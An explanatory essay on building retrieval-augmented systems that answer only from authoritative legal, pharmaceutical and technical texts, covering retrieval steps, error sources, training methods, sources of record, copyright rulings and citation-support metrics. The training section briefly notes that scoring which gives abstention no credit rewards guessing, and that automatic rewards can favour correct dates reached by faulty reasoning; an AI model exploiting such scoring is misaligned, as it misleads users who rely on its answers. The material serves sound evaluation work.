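# Training language models to answer only from authoritative texts and to abstain otherwise

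## The task and the parts of a system that answers from documents

In some fields, an official text settles what is true. A statute sets the deadline for an appeal, and a pharmacopoeia, an official book of standards for medicines, sets how pure a drug must be. Such a text is called a source of record. A system that answers from sources of record takes a question in ordinary language and must either give the text's answer and cite its exact location, or abstain by stating that the text does not settle the question. Most such systems join a search engine to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a combination called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Supplying the right text prevents only some of the model's errors.

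Take an invented regulation with two clauses:

> Clause 1. A person may appeal against the refusal of a permit within 28 days of the date of the notice.
>
> Clause 2. Where the person is an in-patient on the date of the notice, the period in clause 1 runs from the day of discharge.

A user writes: "The council refused my permit on 3 March, while I was in hospital, and I came home on 20 March. When is the deadline for my appeal?" If the notice is dated 3 March, the deadline is 17 April, and working it out requires both clauses. Clause 1 alone gives 31 March. Someone who asked on 5 April and was told 31 March would give up a right of appeal with twelve days left to run.

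### Answers from memory

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the program uses the words so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the question "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", "Charles" gets a high probability, and once it is added, "Darwin" does too. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which training adjusts whenever the model predicts a word badly.

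Predicting the next word of an encyclopedia or a law report takes some knowledge of what such texts contain, so a model's weights come to store many facts. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without a document. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this knowledge is often wrong without any warning in the tone of the answer, and that it leaves out private documents. It also stops at the date of training, which is a serious problem in law even by itself. If the limit in clause 1 had been 21 days until last year, most of the text about it in the training data would still give the old figure.

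Citations to court decisions are hard for this kind of memory. Their form hardly varies (the parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page), so a model learns it well, but the numbers follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied facts with this property, using birthdays as their example. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They prove that a model's rate of invalid output is at least roughly twice its error rate on a simpler task, sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. Skill does not help a model sort facts that have no pattern and are missing from its training text. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays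 wrong after its first stage of training.

Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Applying the point about birthdays to page numbers is an inference, though an easy one.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine" wrote a brief citing decisions that the chatbot had made up, and a colleague signed and filed it. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) found that the reporter citation for one of these decisions, "Varghese", belonged to a different, real case, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm. The problem has since grown. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than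 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the rate of fabrication has not fallen steadily with newer models.

### From the question to a checked answer

With RAG, the model no longer has to answer from memory alone. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes this as a move from a closed-book to an open-book setting. Systems differ in detail but carry out their steps in much the same order.

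**Splitting.** Before anyone asks a question, a program converts the documents to clean text and cuts them into passages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at natural boundaries such as sentences or sections, letting neighbouring passages overlap a little, and storing headings and dates alongside them. Other systems cut at a fixed length. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested lengths from 80 to 140 tokens, discarded fragments below about 20, and recorded each time whether the answer had survived. Clause 1 has nineteen words, so as a separate passage it would be right at that threshold. Assuming it is kept, the splitter turns the regulation into two passages, each labelled with the regulation's name and the clause number.

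**Indexing and keyword search.** For keyword search, a program builds an inverted index, which lists every word in the collection with the passages that contain it. A common scoring rule is BM25, which Jurafsky and Martin give in this form for a question *q* and a passage *d*:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{df_t}\cdot\frac{tf_{t,d}}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{|d_{avg}|}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

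*N* is the number of passages, *df* the number that contain the word *t*, and *tf* the number of times *t* occurs in *d*. Rare words therefore count more. The setting *k* (usually 1.2 to 2) limits the effect of repetition, and *b* (about 0.75) adjusts for long passages.

Suppose the collection holds twenty passages of about equal length and contains only two of the question's distinctive words. "Permit" occurs in ten passages, and "appeal" occurs in two of those ten. With *k* at 1.2 and logarithms to base 10, "appeal" adds 0.45 to the score of clause 1 and "permit" adds 0.14, for a total of 0.59. Clause 2 scores zero because the user wrote "hospital" and "came home", while the clause has "in-patient" and "discharge". The question and the clause share only "the", "on" and "in", which the search in this example skips because they are on its stop list of very common words.

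**Embedding search.** An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for each passage in advance and one for the question when it arrives. To score a passage, it multiplies the passage's list by the question's list entry by entry and adds up the products. This search can connect "hospital" with "in-patient". Suppose it ranks clause 2 first and clause 1 second.

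**Merging.** The two searches score on different scales, so a system may merge their results by rank. *Multimodal Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Document Understanding using Open-Source SLMs* (2026) takes 75 candidates from each search and merges them by reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 25. A passage's score is the sum of 1/(25 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. If clause 1 ranks first in the keyword list, its score is 1/26 + 1/27, about 0.076. Clause 2, the exception, ranks first in one list but is missing from the other, so its score is 1/26, about 0.038. It ends up eleventh out of twenty, below clause 1 and the nine other passages with the word "permit", because even low ranks in both lists add up to more than 1/26.

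**Reranking.** A reranker can correct such errors. This model takes the question and one passage together and returns a relevance score. That is more accurate than comparing precomputed embeddings but far too slow for a whole collection, so systems run it on a shortlist. In the example, it lifts clause 2 to second place and passes on three passages: the two clauses and one about permit fees. A shortlist of ten would have excluded the exception before reranking. Not every reranker helps. *A Systems-Level Analysis* found little measurable effect from one that used nearly the same similarity signal as the search before it.

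**The prompt and the answer.** The language model now receives a prompt, a single text that contains the labelled passages, the question and an instruction. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one instruction that tells the model to use only the search results, warns that some may be irrelevant, and asks for a citation with every factual claim. The model's weights are unchanged, so its parametric knowledge can still enter the answer. A correct answer would be: "You may appeal until 17 April. The limit is 28 days (clause 1), and because you were in hospital on the date of the notice, it runs from your discharge on 20 March (clause 2)."

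If the model generates **citations** token by token, like the rest of the answer, it can produce a label that matches no source. In *AquiLLM* (2026), a system for scientific research, a citation can point only to a passage that the search returned, and clicking it opens the document with the passage highlighted. This rule prevents invented sources, but the model can still cite a real passage that is irrelevant to the sentence it is attached to.

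Some systems then **check** the answer. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps the five best passages after reranking, extracts the factual claims from the answer, and compares each claim with those passages without searching again. For the appeal question, the checker would give separate verdicts on the 28-day period, its start on the day of discharge, and the date of 17 April.

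Some systems do not keep strictly to this fixed order. In agent-based RAG, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the system searches only when that seems useful and chooses which collection to search. An agent can also search again after reading the first results. If the first search had returned only clause 2, the phrase "the period in clause 1" could have prompted such a system to search for clause 1.

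### Four places where an error can enter

Magesh and colleagues warn that any of the smaller steps can introduce an error. For someone who has to trust the answer, these steps can be grouped into four.

The collection may lack clause 2 because whoever assembled it left the clause out or loaded a version from before its enactment, in which case no search will find it. The search may also miss clause 2 when the collection does contain it, as nearly happened above. In both cases, the model's prompt contains clause 1 but not clause 2, and the model will likely answer 31 March with a correct citation to clause 1. That answer will probably pass a check against the saved passages, since clause 1 does set a limit of 28 days from the notice. Only a fresh search, or a person who knows the regulation, would expose the mistake.

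The model may also misread the text it receives. Even with both clauses in the prompt, it might count from 3 March, or extend the limit for someone who entered hospital a week after the notice. In this case a checker at least has the text that contradicts the answer. Finally, the answer may be right but the citation wrong, as when the model correctly gives 17 April but cites the passage on fees. The user then has no supporting text to show an official who disputes the date.

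Several of these can occur in one answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool presented a real decision by a Judge Brinkema, from a federal court in Virginia, as Wilgarten's. No collection could have contained his opinions, but the search still returned a decision, and the model based its answer on it, with a citation that led to the genuine document. It would have been better for the tool to reply that its search had found no opinions by a judge of that name.

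### Three kinds of training

Basic RAG does not change the model. Developers give it the passages and rely on it to use them correctly. They can also train the model to answer from passages. All training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word over enormous amounts of text, and three further kinds of training build on it.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, making each response more probable, token by token, given its instruction. An example for the appeal question would contain the question, the three passages and the answer with its two citations. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, this stage teaches a question-and-answer format and often particular sequences of tokens. A model might therefore learn to write answers that look well cited before it gets any better at using the passages.

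Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected by a person or another model. It makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less, so it can also teach a model what to avoid, such as the answer of 31 March. What the model learns depends on who chose and why. Jurafsky and Martin adapt a pair from an existing dataset in which the prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen answer quotes a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That choice is sensible for malaria, but a dataset full of such pairs could teach a model not to abstain.

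Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Preference training often uses the same algorithms, with a score that stands in for human judgement. With verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic test, which suits tasks such as arithmetic where right and wrong are clear. A program could check whether the model's date is 17 April and whether its answer mentions clause 2. But it would also reward a model that reached the right date through faulty reasoning and cited the clause without using it. And if abstaining scores zero, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, guessing is again the better strategy.

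## What makes a collection of texts closed and authoritative

The invented permit regulation existed in a single version. Real statutes, court decisions and standards circulate in many copies, on paper, on government websites and in commercial databases, and the copies do not always agree. A title is therefore not enough to identify the source of record, which is the version that prevails for a given question and date when two copies differ. Anyone who builds a collection for a RAG system can check whether a copy meets this definition, and the copy that is easiest to download often does not.

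### Law

The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal statutes by subject in 54 titles. Under section 204 of the U.S. Code's *Title 1—General Provisions*, the text of a title that Congress has enacted as a whole is "legal evidence" of the law. The text of any other title is only "prima facie" evidence, meaning a court accepts it until someone shows that the original act reads differently. According to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Positive Law Codification* (2026), Congress has enacted 27 titles this way, which make up only about 25% of the Code. Title 21, on food and drugs, is not one of them, although the Office, which edits the Code for the House of Representatives, has prepared a bill to enact it.

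Everything in the other titles of the Code is still law. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *The Term "Positive Law"* explains that Congress passed the provisions in separate acts, and editors then selected and arranged them. Congress has a reason to be careful about giving such arrangements full legal force. In 1874 it enacted a restatement of federal law and repealed the acts being restated, but the restatement turned out to contain numerous errors. When the present Code first appeared in 1926, Congress left the older acts in place, and the chairman of the responsible House committee asked readers to check the Code for mistakes, noting that it was "only presumed to be the law."

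The official text of an agency regulation may not be the current one. The official edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) is published on paper and on the government website govinfo. Under the publication rules in the eCFR's *Code of Federal Regulations*, each volume comes out at least once a year and includes amendments up to an "as of" date. The eCFR is an unofficial web version that government editors update daily. Its editors tell legal researchers to verify their results against the official edition and the Federal Register, the daily gazette that publishes amendments. Suppose clause 1 of the permit regulation were a federal rule, and its limit rose from 21 to 28 days in October. The following March, an official volume current to the previous 1 July would still give 21 days, so a system could cite an official text for a deadline that no longer applied.

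A developer can reconstruct the current text from official parts, because the online edition of the Federal Register (2026) has the same legal standing as the paper one. But a text on a government website is not necessarily official. Govinfo hosts compilations of statutes alongside the official CFR, and its compilation of U.S. Congress's *Federal Register Modernization Act of 2024* opens with a note that it is not an official version.

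American case law has no single official file. For the Supreme Court, the printed bound volume controls if any other copy differs from it, according to *United States Reports*, a sales page of the Government Publishing Office. Those volumes come out years late. In January 2018, Citeblog, a blog on legal citation, estimated that a decision released that week would not reach final printed form until 2023, though a new Reporter of Decisions has since begun to clear the backlog. Citeblog's *Open and Timely Access to Final, Official, Citable U.S. Caselaw* (2024) counts 27 states whose high courts treat volumes printed by a private company, Thomson Reuters, as the official version of their opinions. The federal courts below the Supreme Court, with one exception, rely on the same company's books. Lawyers rarely open these books because they read the decisions online. Illinois's appellate courts,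 by contrast, have authenticated their online texts since 2016.

A nationwide collection of court decisions will mix official and unofficial copies, and it should record which is which. Even an official copy may contain a rule that no longer holds, because a decision stays in the bound volume after a later court overrules it.

### Medicines

A monograph is a pharmacopoeia's entry for one substance or product, and it gives tests and limits for identity, strength and purity. A private non-profit organisation writes the United States Pharmacopeia, but section 351 of title 21 of the US Code gives its monographs legal force. A drug that goes by a name recognised in an official compendium, such as the Pharmacopeia, counts as adulterated and is illegal to sell if its strength differs from the compendium's standard or its quality or purity falls below it. The statute names the Pharmacopeia and its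 supplements but no particular edition, so a revision can change the legal standard without a vote in Congress.

As an exception, the same section lets a manufacturer depart from the standard if the label plainly states the difference. A system that held only the Pharmacopeia could answer whether a batch of tablets meets the monograph, but not whether a batch that fails it is unlawful. It would need section 351 to answer that. Because title 21 is not an enacted title, the authoritative wording of section 351 is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, as amended.

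The European Pharmacopoeia rests on a 1964 Council of Europe convention, in which the member states agreed to make its monographs official standards in their own countries. The European Union's Directive 2001/83/EC then required companies seeking approval for a medicine to apply the monographs to every substance that has one. It also required them to declare impurities that their manufacturing method might leave and that the monograph does not control. A monograph is therefore binding, but it does not list everything that can be wrong with a substance.

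### Technical standards

A technical standard is a private recommendation until a law adopts it. Legislatures and agencies usually do this by naming the standard without reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For federal regulations, *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. The agency must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. The incorporation covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved, and later revisions do not count until the agency amends its rule. For the United States Pharmacopeia, by contrast, the legal requirements change when the book is revised. The wording of *What is the proper language of incorporation?* in the unofficial eCFR, as displayed in August 2026, matches the official edition of 2018.

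States and cities incorporate standards too, often through an intermediate document. Restrepo (2026), in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, describes how Philadelphia adopted the 2018 edition of the International Building Code, a private model code, as its own building code. That code refers to ten standards on steel and aluminium from ASTM International, a non-profit publisher. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten, but Philadelphia's code still uses the older versions. A builder needs those older versions to comply with the code, although an engineer who wants the best current practice should read the new ones. A system that always prefers the latest edition would give the builder the wrong version of nine of the ten standards.

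Date and edition are still not enough, because a city may amend a standard when adopting it. UpCodes, the company in that case, runs a searchable library of building codes. It makes users choose a jurisdiction, then shows the version of the standard in force there, with any local amendments.

### Three meanings of "closed"

People who call a collection closed may mean that it is restricted, complete or fixed. A collection is restricted if the system may base its claims only on the texts in it, complete if it contains everything that bears on a certain kind of question, and fixed if it holds the texts as they stood on a stated date. A collection can have any one of these properties without the others.

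ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine restricted to a collection that was neither naturally fixed nor complete. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes a program that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions and wrote no text of its own. Courts decide new cases every day, and opinions alone cannot be complete for legal questions because a statute may have changed the rule since.

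A CFR volume loaded into an ordinary chatbot is fixed, but it is not complete, because it does not reprint the standards that its rules incorporate by reference. The model can also add things from its parametric knowledge. The list of enacted titles that accompanies section 204 is complete for the single question of which titles have been enacted. It is not fixed, since Congress may enact another title next year, and a chatbot that reads it can still use other material.

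Fixing a collection at a particular date can be useful, because someone in a dispute about events in 2019 needs the rules that applied in 2019. U.S. Congress's *Federal Register Modernization Act of 2024* (2025) allows an electronic Code of Federal Regulations that lets readers retrieve the version in effect on a chosen date. A fixed date does harm only if the system leaves it out of the answer.

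For these systems, a closed corpus is one that is restricted and fixed. When a search finds nothing, what a system may conclude depends on whether the corpus is also complete.

### When silence is an answer

If an airline's timetable shows no flight from Oslo to Lima, there is none. The timetable contains no sentence to that effect. Readers supply it, because they assume that the airline lists all its flights. The logician Raymond Reiter gave this habit a precise form in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978) and called it the closed-world assumption. For a database *D*, it adds the negation of every simple statement *A* that does not follow from *D*:

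$$\text{CWA}(D)=D\cup\{\neg A : A \text{ is a simple statement and } D\nvdash A\}$$

Here, a simple statement is one without "or" or "if", such as "flight 12 goes to Lima". Without the closed-world assumption, a statement that does not follow from the database is unknown rather than false.

Reiter also showed that the method can produce contradictions. Suppose a judgment establishes that either the landlord or the council had to repair a wall, but not which. "The landlord had to repair it" does not follow, so the rule adds that the landlord did not have to. It adds the same for the council, and together the two additions contradict the judgment. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of plain facts and rules that each have a single conclusion. Timetables and registers have that form, but judgments often do not.

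In law, it is safe to assume that a list excludes whatever it doesn't mention if the lawmaker meant the list to be exhaustive. Title 21 of the U.S. Code is missing from the list of enacted titles, so it is not an enacted title, and the Law Revision Counsel's account of its unfinished bill confirms this. Similarly, a substance that the federal schedules of controlled drugs do not cover is not a scheduled substance. But a missing name does not always mean that the item is excluded. The drug schedules cover many salts and isomers (chemical variants) by a general phrase, so a substance can be covered without being named. Title 26, on taxes, is missing from the list of enacted titles, but according to a note below the list, its sections are identical to those of a separate code that Congress did enact. A listed number can also be misleading. The list still has an entry for "Title 34, Navy", with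 a reference to title 10, but today's title 34 deals with crime control, and editors compiled it from existing statutes in 2017. A model that matched only the number would wrongly report today's title 34 as enacted.

The system also needs access to the whole list. A RAG system that retrieves only the three closest matches from forty passages does not read the other thirty-seven, so it cannot establish that something is absent from the list. A question about absence requires a lookup through every entry.

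Case reports work differently, because courts decide only what the parties bring before them. In the ROSS case, the trial judge asked the appeal court whether Westlaw's Key Number System, a scheme for indexing opinions by legal topic, was original enough for copyright. ROSS never argued the point in its briefs, so the court declined to address it. The opinion contains no ruling that the system lacks originality, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the court found it original. A good answer would make clear that the question is undecided.

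Sometimes it is unclear whether a list of exceptions is complete. Suppose the person who was refused a permit had been in prison instead of in hospital. Clause 2 of the invented regulation delays the start of the 28 days for in-patients and mentions nobody else. If it contains all the exceptions, the prisoner's 28 days run from the date of the notice. But a general statute on appeals might let a tribunal extend any deadline, or a court might have read clause 2 more broadly than its words. A legal maxim supports the narrow reading by holding that naming one thing excludes others, but courts do not always follow it. Because the two clauses cannot settle the question, a careful system would tell the prisoner that the regulation contains an extension for in-patients and none for prisoners, but that another law might provide one.

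The layout of a list is a poor guide to whether the list is complete. The US copyright statute gives four numbered factors for deciding whether copying is "fair use", meaning that it needs no permission, but Restrepo calls them nonexclusive. The sentence that introduces them uses the word "include", which another section defines as illustrative. A system that splits the statute into passages could easily retrieve the factors without that definition.

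### Who may copy and search the texts

Federal judicial opinions are free of copyright, and Thomson Reuters claims none in the opinions on Westlaw, its legal database. It does claim copyright in its headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that its editors place above each opinion. Users can easily mistake a headnote for the court's own words, but headnotes are not a source of record. Since a ruling of 29 September 2026, it is also risky to train a competing product on them.

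That ruling concerned how ROSS trained its search engine. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. Each passage was labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair use, since ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a highly similar purpose.

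Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors in its guidelines to generally follow the court's language. But the trial judge found infringement only for 2,243 headnotes, where the memo's question closely resembled the headnote and clearly differed from the opinion. The case did not concern training a search engine on the opinions themselves.

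Five months earlier the same court, with one judge in common, had reached the opposite result on standards. ASTM had sued UpCodes for posting the ten steel and aluminium standards online, free to anyone with an account. Restrepo's opinion holds that this was probably fair use, because UpCodes publishes the standards as law, whereas ASTM publishes them as good practice. The opinion relies on a 2023 decision from Washington, D.C., which had allowed a non-profit group to post 184 incorporated standards. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court confused the company's stated mission with the actual purpose of the copying. Restrepo had tried to answer that point by citing UpCodes' practice of showing only versions that some law has incorporated, even when ASTM has replaced them.

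The UpCodes ruling is tentative because it only upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying while the case continues. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court lacked sufficient information on harm to ASTM's market and called the evidence of it equivocal. Sales of standards bring in about 70% of ASTM's revenue, and the court acknowledged that a large loss might deter ASTM from writing new ones. The court's reasoning seems to help a RAG system that answers from editions incorporated into law, but it offers little to one that copies the newest edition before any law has adopted it. The court did not consider the training of models.

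Federal agencies must make sure that an incorporated standard is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The agency must explain how people can obtain the text and must place a copy with the Office of the Federal Register, but the publisher may still charge for the standard.

Contracts can restrict the use of texts that copyright does not protect. According to Citeblog, the publishing contracts in New York and California give the public free access to a full database of official decisions, but on terms that effectively prevent competing services from harvesting it. Where Thomson Reuters prints the official volumes, a rival must license the data, as the legal database Lexis does, or buy the books and extract the text. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project offers free digital copies of older decisions from all fifty states, so a small developer can assemble a large historical collection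 more easily than a current one.

The publishers of the United States and European pharmacopoeias sell access by subscription. Neither of the 2026 rulings concerns them. A developer could argue from the UpCodes case that a book that a statute makes binding is also law, but the argument would be harder to make than for Philadelphia's steel standards. The free copies of those standards were superseded editions, and the court could not tell whether they reduced sales of the new ones. A pharmacopoeia's binding edition is the current one, which its publisher sells.

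## When a source supports a claim

A system can have the right edition of an official text and still cite it for something the text does not establish. A source supports a claim if, read in context, it justifies the claim. The difficulty is deciding how much context to consider. Someone checking a citation may read only the cited passage, or may also consider the facts of the case, other laws, or things any lawyer knows, and that choice often determines whether they judge the claim to be supported.

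### Correct answers and grounded answers

Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools by grading every answer for correctness, then grading the correct ones for groundedness. An answer is grounded if its key statements carry valid references to relevant legal documents. For example, a correct answer to "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?" is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the Supreme Court recognised that right, but not if it cites only *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which is about the warnings that police must give to suspects.

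| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | correct | grounded | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | correct | misgrounded | hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | correct | ungrounded | incomplete |
| No, with or without a citation | incorrect | not graded | hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | refusal | not graded | incomplete |

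The answer that cites *Miranda* states the law correctly, but it counts as a hallucination because it falsely presents the case as support. The answer without a citation makes no false statement. It is only incomplete, because a lawyer would still have to find the authority.

For the correctness grade, an answer counts as correct if everything in it is true, even if it addresses only part of the question. For the invented permit regulation, a grader could therefore pass "The general limit is 28 days from the notice", although a user who had been in hospital would take the wrong deadline from it.

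Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the documents that the model received, whether or not those documents were relevant or accurate. Magesh and colleagues use the word in a legal sense, which requires the answer to rest on the authority that governs the question. In one of their tests, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes the *Casey* standard and that no court has overturned. The answer was wrong about the law, even though it may well have been faithful to *Reynolds*.

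The computer-science sense is useful to developers, because an answer that faithfully repeats a bad document points to a fault in the search rather than in the language model. It is of little use to people who rely on the answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but this was true only in that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet the same standard if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in reply to every question.

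### Support in a legal context

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) divides legal support into parts that an annotator can check separately. It defines warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*. If the system offers no authority, *a* denotes its absence. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the proceedings, the type of user and the local ranking of legal sources. The relation covers only consequential claims, those whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does.

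Warrant requires five conditions to hold at the same time. Taranukhin and Shwartz also list eight ways a legal answer can fail. Six of these each violate one of the conditions, and the last two concern how the system responds.

| Condition | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Existence | An invented court decision |
| It supports the proposition | Attribution | *Miranda* cited for same-sex marriage |
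| It applies in the context | Jurisdiction | A California trial order cited as controlling in British Columbia |
| It applies in the context | Procedural posture | A rule for trials applied to an appeal |
| It is current | Temporality | *Casey* cited as the law after 2022 |
| It has the legal status that the answer gives it | Authority status | A dissent presented as the court's ruling |
| (response) | False-premise compliance | Explaining why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, when she had joined the majority |
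| (response) | Epistemic overreach | A firm deadline for a tenant whose location is unknown |

Their main example resembles the permit question but uses a real rule. A user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, and the user asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A plausible answer is yes, under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A).

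The rule exists, is in force, binds the court, and covers deadlines for civil appeals. Its text, which the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit posts online as *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), sets a 30-day limit "except as provided" in three other provisions. One of these, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives every party 60 days if any party is a United States agency. The Department of Veterans Affairs is an agency, so the 30-day limit does not apply and the citation does not support the answer.

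The same answer and citation would have been warranted if the user's opponent had been a private company. The parties also matter in less obvious ways. The Department of Justice tells its lawyers that the 30-day limit applies when the government merely represents a private person, such as a veteran. A veteran who loses to the Department of Veterans Affairs therefore has 60 days to appeal, while a veteran whom government lawyers represent against a private opponent has 30. A system can't tell these cases apart by reading Rule 4 more carefully, because it has to know who the parties are.

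Converting sixty days into a date requires a rule for counting them. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 26. Computing and Extending Time* (2026) excludes the day of the judgment and counts every day after it, including weekends, so the sixtieth day is 30 June.

Rule 4(a)(1)(A) mentions exceptions, so comparing the answer with the cited passage can expose the overstatement. Clause 1 of the permit regulation doesn't mention any, so the wrong date of 31 March can pass the same check.

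An annotator gives each pair of claim and source one of seven support labels. The examples below illustrate the labels with the case of the user who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim and its conditions are met | "You have 60 days", citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) |
| Inferential support | The claim follows through a definition, cross-reference or exception | "The last day is 30 June", citing Rules 4 and 26 |
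| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim or one required condition | "You have 30 days", citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | "Only the agency gets 60 days", citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) |
| No address | The source is on topic but silent on the claim | "You must hire a lawyer to appeal", citing Rule 4 |
| Out of scope | The source does not legally apply | "You have 14 days", citing the rule for criminal defendants |
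| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none settles the matter | A point on which appeals courts disagree |

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested the scheme in a small pilot. They wrote six prompts and three answers to each: one that applied the default rule with a real source, one that broadly refused, and one that made only the claims the sources allowed. The 18 answers contained 42 claim-authority pairs. By design, all 18 passed the checks for a real and topical source. Five of the six default-rule answers failed on warrant, the exception being the appeal against a private company. None of the six refusals made an unwarranted claim, but all six failed a separate test of appropriateness because a more helpful answer was available.

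The pilot tested the labels but no deployed model. It shows that an answer can pass existing checks but fail on warrant. It cannot show how often real systems produce such answers, because the researchers wrote the test answers to fit this pattern. They say their case would be weaker if warrant scores on real outputs rarely changed the verdict that simpler measures give. Labeling also takes a lot of expert time, which they estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a first test set of 250 prompts.

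### Scoring an answer sentence by sentence

Outside law, the usual test is simpler. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a sentence *s* as attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree that "According to *P*, *s*". Here *P* is the part of the collection that the system offers as its source.

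Annotators must often fill in a sentence's missing context before they can apply this test. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The annotator must check the source for the full claim, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether they understood the sentence before showing them the source, because a source can make a vague sentence seem clearer than it is. A sentence that misleads or leaves out important context fails. The test doesn't assess the quality of the source, so a faithful summary of an overruled decision can pass.

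Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this test into two scores that a program can compute. They use an entailment model, written φ, which returns 1 if it judges that a passage establishes a sentence and 0 if not. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of passages that sentence *s*ᵢ cites. The citation recall of the sentence is:

$$\text{recall}(s_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C_i\neq\varnothing \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),s_i)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

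Here, "concat" joins the cited passages into one text, so several passages can support a sentence together. Citation precision looks for superfluous citations. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence by itself and the remaining citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c,s_i)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(\text{concat}(C_i\setminus\{c\}),s_i)=1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. An answer's recall is the average recall of its sentences, and its precision is the average precision of its citations.

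Take a four-sentence answer to the permit question, and suppose that the passage on fees gives only the price of a permit.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general limit for an appeal is 28 days from the date of the notice. | clause 1 | 1 | 1 |
| For someone who was an in-patient on that date, the 28 days run from the day of discharge. | clause 1, clause 2, fees | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
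| Your deadline is therefore 17 April. | none | 0 | none |
| The appeal itself is free. | fees | 0 | 0 |

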